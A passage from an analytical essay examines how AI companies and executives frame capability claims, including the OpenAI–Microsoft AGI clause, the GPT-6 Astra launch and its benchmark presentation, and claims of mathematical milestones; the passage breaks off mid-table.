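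Early publicity can also shorten a lead. Suppose rivals need four months to reproduce a new method once they know it works, roughly the time DeepSeek took to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model. A developer that keeps quiet until its product goes on sale has the market to itself for four months. If it announces the breakthrough two months before the sale, it has only two. This matters most to a company with a method nobody else has, because secrecy does little to protect a method that several companies already have.

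### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the wording the two companies used over the following years. VentureBeat reported that by November 2023 OpenAI stated on its website that the six directors of its nonprofit would decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and commercial terms would not cover any such system. The exclusion was meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by The Decoder.

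OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", which was a loose basis for a contract worth billions of dollars. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies reportedly added a test called "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's exclusive rights if it found that the technology could earn the maximum profits OpenAI owed its investors. In December 2024 The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given investors, put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* puts Microsoft's share at $92 billion at the time.

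The technology only had to be capable of earning the money, so the board would have been judging a forecast. Microsoft also had to approve the method. OpenAI was then losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Neither company published the contract, and the leaked accounts differ in places. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would keep access to everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not.

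In 2025 the clause became an issue in negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring, which needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Altman suggested that AGI was close. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this hype and said the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy. Each man's view of how close AGI was suited his company's interests. The companies also discussed changing the trigger from AGI to superintelligence, which would have taken longer to reach.

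They settled on 28 October 2025. Under the new terms, Microsoft (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A verified declaration would end three things:

- the share of its revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft;
- the exclusive right of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to offer developers direct access to OpenAI's models;
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 in any case.

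Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration of AGI when OpenAI alone could decide.

On 27 February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) said that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". On 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their deal again, and their announcement did not mention AGI. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed at the Astra briefing in September that a contractual trigger no longer existed.

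### Did removing the clause make the claim cheaper?

The clause had given OpenAI a strong financial reason to declare AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts the payments to Microsoft at about 20% of revenue. On annualized revenue of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's level in the autumn of 2026, that is $10 billion a year. To stop paying, OpenAI would have had to convince the panel that it had reached AGI, and a refusal would have embarrassed the company as it prepared to go public.

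The amendment removed both the reward for claiming AGI and the check on the claim. OpenAI's website also no longer assigns its directors the decision about whether AGI has arrived. *Our structure* explains who appoints the board and who chairs its safety committee, but not who would make that decision. An official claim of AGI is now much closer than it used to be to a statement that has no consequences and that nobody verifies.

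The April amendment also left Microsoft with much less reason to object to an exaggerated claim. Before then, it stood to lose money from a declaration of AGI, and it had the expertise and contractual standing to dispute one. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so if a milestone claim raised OpenAI's value by $50 billion, that stake would gain about $13.5 billion.

But the clause had never stopped casual claims about AGI. Late in 2025, after the panel's role had been agreed, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Windows Central reported his suggestion that AGI might already have "whooshed by". No formal declaration followed. At most, the clause made OpenAI careful in its official statements.

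Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* counts 129 days between the amendment and Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", and asks readers to consider the two dates together. The dates show that OpenAI could neither gain nor lose anything under the Microsoft deal by claiming AGI, but not that it dropped the clause in order to make the claim. The companies had discussed removing the clause long before Astra. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to want other cloud providers, since Amazon had just invested in it.

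The dates may be better evidence of how confident OpenAI was. A company that expected a panel to certify its next model within months would have had about $10 billion a year to gain by keeping the clause. OpenAI gave it up. It may have doubted that the panel would agree, or expected the panel to apply a profit test that no 2026 model could pass. Or it may have preferred a cap and a free choice of cloud provider to years of argument with its largest partner. Outsiders can't tell which without the negotiating papers.

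Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could still depend on whether the company goes public or achieves AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI no longer signs deals that end when AGI is reached, because he sees AGI as a "near-term thing".

### The retreat from the word

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term", and *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described other technology leaders backing away from it as well. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, offered Goldman the explanation that dropping the term helps companies avoid regulation.

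Dario Amodei of Anthropic says he has "always disliked" the term AGI, according to Gizmodo, which also lists his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the doubters. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, called AGI marketing "hypnosis". Because definitions of AGI conflict, a careful executive has a good reason to avoid the term.

Altman's position is less clear. Information Age reported that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast shortly before the Astra launch. He also said on the podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed that AGI was a marketing term but disputed that it was irrelevant to OpenAI, which he thinks needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

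The replacement terms are at least as ambitious. The Decoder reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aim to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" when the time came. In May 2026, weeks after the Microsoft clause ended, Altman was promoting "personal AGI", an assistant that helps people reach their own goals, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to 'increase efforts on developing personal AGI'*. Fortune (2026) reported that in July he told another podcast "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people.

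By autumn the preferred word was "superintelligence", which once meant a level well above AGI. *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an order by President Trump that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in federal vocabulary. Elon Musk announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Altman said the new word described current systems more accurately, but he declined to rename OpenAI to OpenSI because brands are hard to change and the word wouldn't make the technology less frightening.

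A label is useful to buyers only if some systems don't qualify for it. If an official vocabulary calls all AI superintelligence, the word applies to spam filters as well as to Astra. Altman's 2028 goal has a date, but buyers would learn more from it if OpenAI said now what it would count as success.

### Warnings of danger as publicity

A company can also advertise a model by warning people about it, since calling a model dangerously good at hacking also tells customers that it is excellent at hacking. On the day Astra came out, Axios published an interview in which Altman said that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". At an earlier preview, he had told important customers that he expected Astra to invent things that mattered, which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

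Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of the suspicion that developers' warnings are hype. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Critics called this hype, and Kersting had voiced a similar suspicion of the industry's warnings a year earlier.

Anthropic's warning had drawbacks for the company that an ordinary boast doesn't. The company waited nine weeks, until 9 June, to sell a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. In the meantime, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro held first place among models on general sale. Semafor reported that Mythos's abilities also drew scrutiny from regulators, and that the Pentagon had banned the model. These drawbacks make the warning more credible, though nobody can calculate by how much. But Anthropic also got a great deal of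 attention, and a company short of chips might have had to ration a large new model anyway.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend. That is a large lead in a market where the best general models are usually weeks apart. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

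The evidence supports the warning about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws better than the warning about its ability to find them. A defender who took "a leap in hacking ability" to mean that Mythos would find far more flaws than earlier models was relying on the weaker part. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model depended more on exploitation, since a tool that turns known flaws into attacks helps criminals even if it finds nothing new. The warning may also have been effective advertising, but that alone doesn't make it an overstatement. Epoch AI could test it because Anthropic had named a particular ability, whereas a phrase like "unknown waters" is too vague to test that way.

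### Musk on Grok and Google on its own research

On 10 November 2026 Elon Musk admitted that Grok 4.8, which his company had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*). The admission did him little harm, because outside testers would have published the comparison soon after the release. Musk also predicted that the next version, Grok 5, would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. No one could check that prediction yet, and it gave customers a reason to wait, as early product announcements do. Admitting that Grok 4.8 was behind probably made his forecast about Grok 5 easier to believe.

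Musk had chosen a fixed target, so Grok 5 could pass Opus 5.5 and still be behind, because Anthropic might well have released something better by then.

Google DeepMind's statements about its research changed within weeks. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the lab attributed the result to extra compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International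 reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. Google released new models between the two statements. AI could also account for a large part of each gain without making the gains come faster, if progress from other sources had slowed. "No significant speed-up" refers to a rate, which an index can measure, but there is no agreed unit for measuring "a major factor".

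The incentives differed as well. A measured report that AI is accelerating its own development invites questions from governments that a company would like to avoid. In an interview about fast releases, the same idea makes the company look strong, particularly after Anthropic's acceleration had become public. This may explain the change in emphasis, but two statements are too few to prove it. Google could settle the matter by publishing an updated index that includes its November models, along with an estimate of what the gain would have been without AI's help.

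## How a claim outruns its evidence: the launch of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published dozens of test scores for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president told reporters that the AGI era had begun. Most of the scores are sound if readers take the test conditions into account. Buyers could still expect too much of the model, because OpenAI and others picked, compared and summarised the scores in ways that flattered it.

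### Who said that AGI had arrived

Greg Brockman hedged nearly everything he told reporters about AGI. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. Siegler recounts that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Android Authority noted that he stopped short of declaring AGI on the company's behalf, but he gave his own opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

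Brockman was vaguer still in a pre-launch interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thought AI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" at about that time, but "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". An opinion poll could check whether AI had crossed that threshold, though it would measure people's impressions of AI rather than what AI can do.

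OpenAI did not claim AGI on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. It called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and listed what it could do. News coverage, however, presented the opinion of OpenAI's president as the company's claim. Axios attributed "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI in its headline, and Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI claimed the model marked AGI's arrival. That was predictable, since Brockman was speaking as president at the company's own launch. OpenAI got the publicity of declaring AGI without having to define the term.

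Three days later, on Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the claim without qualification, writing on X: "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. He also promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

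Huang was careless even with a number that people could check. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that an earlier version of Huang's post said Astra had trained on 300,000 Nvidia chips. He deleted that version and changed the number to 100,000. TechSpot noted that Huang had also announced AGI in March and had since described the milestone as senseless on a call with investors. Roytburg found that the stock market did not react to the September post. This is weak evidence against the idea that AGI claims raise share prices, because OpenAI, the company that stood to gain most, had no publicly traded shares.

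### Superlatives and the scores beneath them

OpenAI wrote on its launch page that Astra "is the best model for software engineering to date". The company's own table of coding results covers six tests. Astra leads on three, including OpenAI's internal test, and trails an Anthropic model on the other three by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Those gaps are too small to show that Astra is worse, but the results don't support calling it the best.

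The claim that Astra is "the world's most intelligent" model has a similar problem. Astra led Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI also published the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave Astra 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a figure that contradicts its slogan. A reader would have needed to study the tables, not just the opening paragraph, to get a fairly accurate idea of the model.

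### Two harnesses, two scores

The most widely quoted result was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra under two harnesses and published both sets of scores:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
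| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each move in a game is a separate request to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discards the model's private reasoning between moves, so the model sees its past actions and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages. The model therefore has to work out the game again and again.

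The Provider Adapter uses two settings from OpenAI's own software. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, compaction, replaces the history with a summary when it gets too long. With both on, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning set to "none", far above its best result under the standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the one that scored 62.7%, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

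OpenAI's launch table set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous best model. Sol's score came from the standard harness. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote OpenAI's post on the two settings, conceded in kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* that the comparison was "not apples-to-apples". He said OpenAI had no score for Sol on the private games with the new settings, and guessed that it would be about 30%. The full picture looks like this:

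| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (Sanders's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The models differ by row and the harnesses by column. OpenAI compared the top-left score with the bottom-right one, so it credited the model with the effect of changing both. By that comparison, Astra scored 13 times as high as Sol. When both models used the same harness, Astra scored eight times as high with the standard harness and a little over three times as high with the adapter. Any of these is a very large improvement for one generation.

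OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had reported 99.9% against 7.8% without that caveat. The launch table also listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, its score with the standard harness. Opus 5 had cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so the table can't show how much better Astra is than its rivals at these games.

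OpenAI still has a good argument for the adapter. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, use the same settings, so the higher score is closer to what customers get. Human players could also remember what they had just tried. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games without the extra help. The adapter score is the better guide to how a product performs, but OpenAI used it in a comparison, for which the standard harness is the better guide.

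Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as closed to rival developers. The Next Web disagrees, since any OpenAI customer can switch on the two settings. Other companies can't run their models through OpenAI's software, but they are free to build the same features.

### Figures that moved after publication

OpenAI published the launch page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and restored it by about 5 p.m. It told Fortune that the cause was a bug, then that it was an internet outage, and finally that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the scores had nothing to do with it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that several figures had changed in the meantime, though some then changed back.

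| Result | 2:23 p.m., 3 September | About 5:20 p.m. | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. For a few hours, Astra's lead in mathematics over Anthropic's best model doubled from 10 points to 20. A later copy of the page shows Fable 5.1 at its original 87.8%.

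An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. Noise can explain part of this. The FrontierMath scores in the table all fit a set of 41 problems, each worth about 2.4 points. Sol's score dipped by one problem and Fable's by four, which is rather a lot for noise. The correction doesn't look like a best estimate either, because OpenAI then reversed it twice.

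The hallucination figures are harder to judge. Both models improved by two to three points and both changed back, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it ran or scored the test rather than adjusting Astra alone. The effect still favoured Astra, as Sol's rate went from three times Astra's to nearly five times. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI's technical report on the model gives barely any details of this benchmark and omits the number of questions. A rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about four points either way if it comes from 100 questions, but less than half a point if it comes from 10,000.

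Reuel and Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", which means re-running a test under different conditions and keeping the best result. If a model's true score is 90% and separate runs typically vary by two points, the best of six runs will average about 92.5%, with no change in the model. OpenAI did pick the best of several settings, and a note on the page says that scores are "the maximum at any effort". An early draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at the "max" setting. The published 99.9% came from the "high" setting, so the choice added only 1.3 points.

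Not all of the revisions helped OpenAI. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical benchmark. Sol's score on a new test of hacking skill rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement look smaller, and OpenAI later restored the lower score. Its explanations are difficult to reconcile. It told Fortune that the higher score reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, but in a footnote on the page it attributes the lower score to a limit that customers wouldn't face. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on evaluation at Snorkel AI, thinks last-minute changes are normal because companies are still adjusting the model and its settings in the final days. That is plausible, and the evidence fits a rushed launch at least as well as a deliberate scheme, but in either case buyers who read the page that evening saw the wrong figures.

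### The missing test of economic work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and OpenAI has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval, which includes tasks from 44 occupations. The launch page has no GDPval score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* cited the missing score as a reason to doubt how much the launch proved about AGI.

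Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, which ranks models with chess-style ratings. It rated Astra roughly 80 points below Sol on launch day and about 45 points below by 9 September. By the usual formula, Astra's work would beat Sol's about 39 times in 100 at the first gap and 44 times in 100 at the second. Astra may have rated lower because it stops too early. Artificial Analysis counted 24 steps per task for Astra, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1.

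Milgrom's salesman theory predicts that OpenAI would leave out GDPval if it had run the test and found a similar drop. Outsiders can't tell whether it ran the test, so they can't be sure the omission means the result was bad. OpenAI did report other tests of office work, and those results were also mixed. On AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for Sol and 31.4% for Fable 5.1. A customer could reasonably buy Astra on those results, but they are poor evidence that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, because it failed more than half of the tasks.

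The omission matters more because Brockman raised AGI instead of discussing only computer use and mathematics. Under OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the most relevant evidence was a test that OpenAI had designed but did not report.

### Credit for another system's work

A product gets borrowed credit when people judge it by what a different system did. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI was open about this, but someone who hears in the same week that OpenAI has reached AGI and solved the problem may still credit the model on sale with both.

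Astra's safety restrictions create a similar confusion. OpenAI advertised a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It ran the test without the commercial product's safeguards, and the version that went on sale refuses to write such attacks. The score is a fair measure of the model's ability and is important for safety, but a security firm that bought Astra because of it could not have used that ability at launch.

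### What independent testers found

Astra also drew praise from people with no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. ARC Prize called it a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is a demanding comparison because the median covers only people who finished the level. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even successful models would need far more trial and error than people.

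The way Astra played also looks much more like working out the rules than remembering the answers. It wrote itself compact notes in an algebra-like shorthand it had made up, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a different set of tools for each game, including a route-finder for a maze and a program to predict how patrolling guards would move.

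According to a comment in the Hacker News thread, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, had predicted that a leading model would need about a year to master this one. It took six months. But ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Artificial Analysis saw much less progress. On launch day, Astra scored 61 on its index, the same as Sol, five points behind Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Astra's hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, but it got worse at customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. It also cost about 75% more per task than Sol at the highest setting.

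A model's total score on the index can stay flat despite a step change on ARC-AGI-3, because the index averages many kinds of work and large gains on some can be offset by losses on others. Within days, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private questions, and then scored Astra and Fable 5.1 as equal. This changed the order at the top, although neither company had changed its model.

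Astra's lead was short. Live Science reported that OpenAI abandoned the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November and was roughly level with its best rivals on the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists the September model as deprecated, with a score of 57 on a harder version of the index than the one on which it scored 61.

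### Astra against the definitions

AGI Society compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 to the DeepMind levels. For some tests, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on several others. The comparison shows how narrow the evidence was, since the launch scores are mostly for mathematics, coding, science, hacking and computer use. It doesn't produce a verdict, and AGI Society says that no generally accepted test exists.

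Measured against the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, Astra has moved further towards being "highly autonomous" than towards outperforming humans at most paid work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* makes this distinction, and the scores support it. Astra completes long computer tasks that Sol could not, but its score of 41.4% on business workflows is far from showing that it outperforms humans across most of the economy.

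Astra is clearly at least "Emerging AGI" on the DeepMind levels. To reach "Competent", it would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Its game results are the best evidence so far that it can learn new skills, but only within a single session.

Memory is the main obstacle under *A Definition of AGI*. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work when a long coding job outgrows its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would count this as a workaround that hides a missing ability. Brockman, however, told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether memories sit in the model's parameters or on a "scratchpad", provided the system can learn from its user and adapt. He is right that an employer would care only about the result. But OpenAI's launch scores include no test of whether Astra learns a job over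 weeks, so they didn't test his standard either.

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours, writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Astra's results bear directly on one of them, learning a new video game quickly, and indirectly on two others, writing code and formalising proofs. OpenAI reported no results on the tasks involving films, novels, biographies, or prize-winning books and screenplays.

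The research firm Forrester took the opposite view in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools, and had divided AGI's arrival into four stages. Its analysts judged that Astra had reached the first. They gave it full credit for building tools, since it had written its own programs while playing. They thought it learned well enough, though it lost what it had learned at the end of each run, and they called collaboration its weakest point. They also accused independent critics such as Marcus of shifting the definition of AGI towards superintelligence.

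Forrester's argument is better than Huang's because Forrester named its criteria a year in advance, so anyone can dispute the scoring. But its first stage is a weak standard. It requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is nearly the opposite of "general" and of the charter's "highly autonomous". It also requires the system to carry out related tasks over several days, and the analysts didn't say how Astra met that requirement. Forrester's complaint that Marcus moved the goalposts is only partly fair. Several of his ten tasks demand more than ordinary people can do, but he published them in December 2024, before the definition that Forrester accuses him of abandoning.

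Astra was therefore AGI by a standard that requires competence under supervision, but OpenAI had not shown that it was AGI by its own standard. A buyer who heard "Welcome to the AGI era" could not tell which standard OpenAI meant. Within an hour of the launch page appearing on Hacker News, one commenter, citing the ARC score, was ready to call Astra AGI. Another watched the demonstration video, in which Astra uploaded photos and recoloured a slide, and called the whole thing farcical.

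### Selective reporting at other companies

OpenAI's rivals have done similar things, sometimes with less disclosure. In 2025 Meta denied reports that its published Llama 4 results came from an internal version different from the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Critics also accused Elon Musk's xAI of publishing misleading charts for Grok 3.

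Arena, the website where visitors vote on pairs of answers, had a more general weakness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating was typically off by 10 points, the highest-rated one would appear about 20 points better than it was. In March 2026 only 25 points separated the best models of four companies on Arena, so a company that tested enough versions could gain most of that difference by luck.

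Testers have adapted since then. ARC Prize now publishes labeled scores from both harnesses side by side for every model. Artificial Analysis added more private questions to its index to make gaming harder. Companies disclose more than Meta did, and archived web pages let journalists catch changes within hours. Chen would like companies to explain what they changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI's page has 17 footnotes, including one that explains Sol's two hacking scores, but it doesn't list the figures that changed on launch day.

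## Mathematical milestones, where the result can be checked

A proof is harder to exaggerate than a benchmark score, because a mathematician can check it line by line without knowing which model wrote it or under what settings. Since 2025, OpenAI, Google and a mathematician at Anthropic have announced mathematical milestones, sometimes within days of one another. Outsiders could soon tell whether the mathematics was right, but they had much more trouble deciding who deserved credit and what the results implied about the models.

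### Two gold medals in three days

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school pupils attempt six new problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had scored 35 of the 42 points. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Google scored 28 points the year before, a silver medal, according to Maginative.

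The Olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score, as TweakTown reported in *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. The difference mattered because the threshold for gold that year was 35, so one lost point would have meant silver. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking scheme, which is private. OpenAI published its proofs, and its score has held up.

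The companies also disagreed about when to announce their results. OpenAI announced its result on a Saturday and Google on the following Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the Olympiad's board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to be recognised first. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his company had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an organiser had asked.

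Going first probably helped OpenAI a little. The headline of Jackson's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* (2025) presents the officially graded result as catching up with the privately graded one. The Olympiad's markers could vouch only for the proofs, and Dolinar also cautioned that the Olympiad could not verify how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped.

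### The ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of them are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the work, conceded that the model had found only existing solutions, but pointed out that searching the literature is hard. Even Bloom, a specialist who maintains a list of these problems, had missed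 the papers.

The proofs in those papers were correct and the mistake was about novelty, so checking the mathematics alone would not have exposed it. Bloom could correct it within days because Weil had made a specific claim about listed problems, and anyone could look up the papers. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" contains no claim specific enough to check this way. Vague claims are therefore safer for a company that wants to avoid an embarrassing retraction.

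The following May, an internal OpenAI model did solve an Erdős problem from 1946, a result mentioned in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. This time nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported.

### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blow-up. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't do it, so the question is about the equations and has no immediate practical use. The Euler equations are a simpler version without friction.

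The Clay problem allows an outside force on the fluid only if the force is smooth, meaning mathematically well behaved throughout, because an infinite force could produce an infinite speed. The official problem has four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unbounded space or in a pattern that repeats in every direction. In statements C and D, which cover the same two settings, some smooth force leads to a breakdown.

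Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built blow-ups by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used several companies' models to solve this problem for the Euler equations. OpenAI then solved it for Navier–Stokes.

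| Date | Who | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | a version of Euler | rough |
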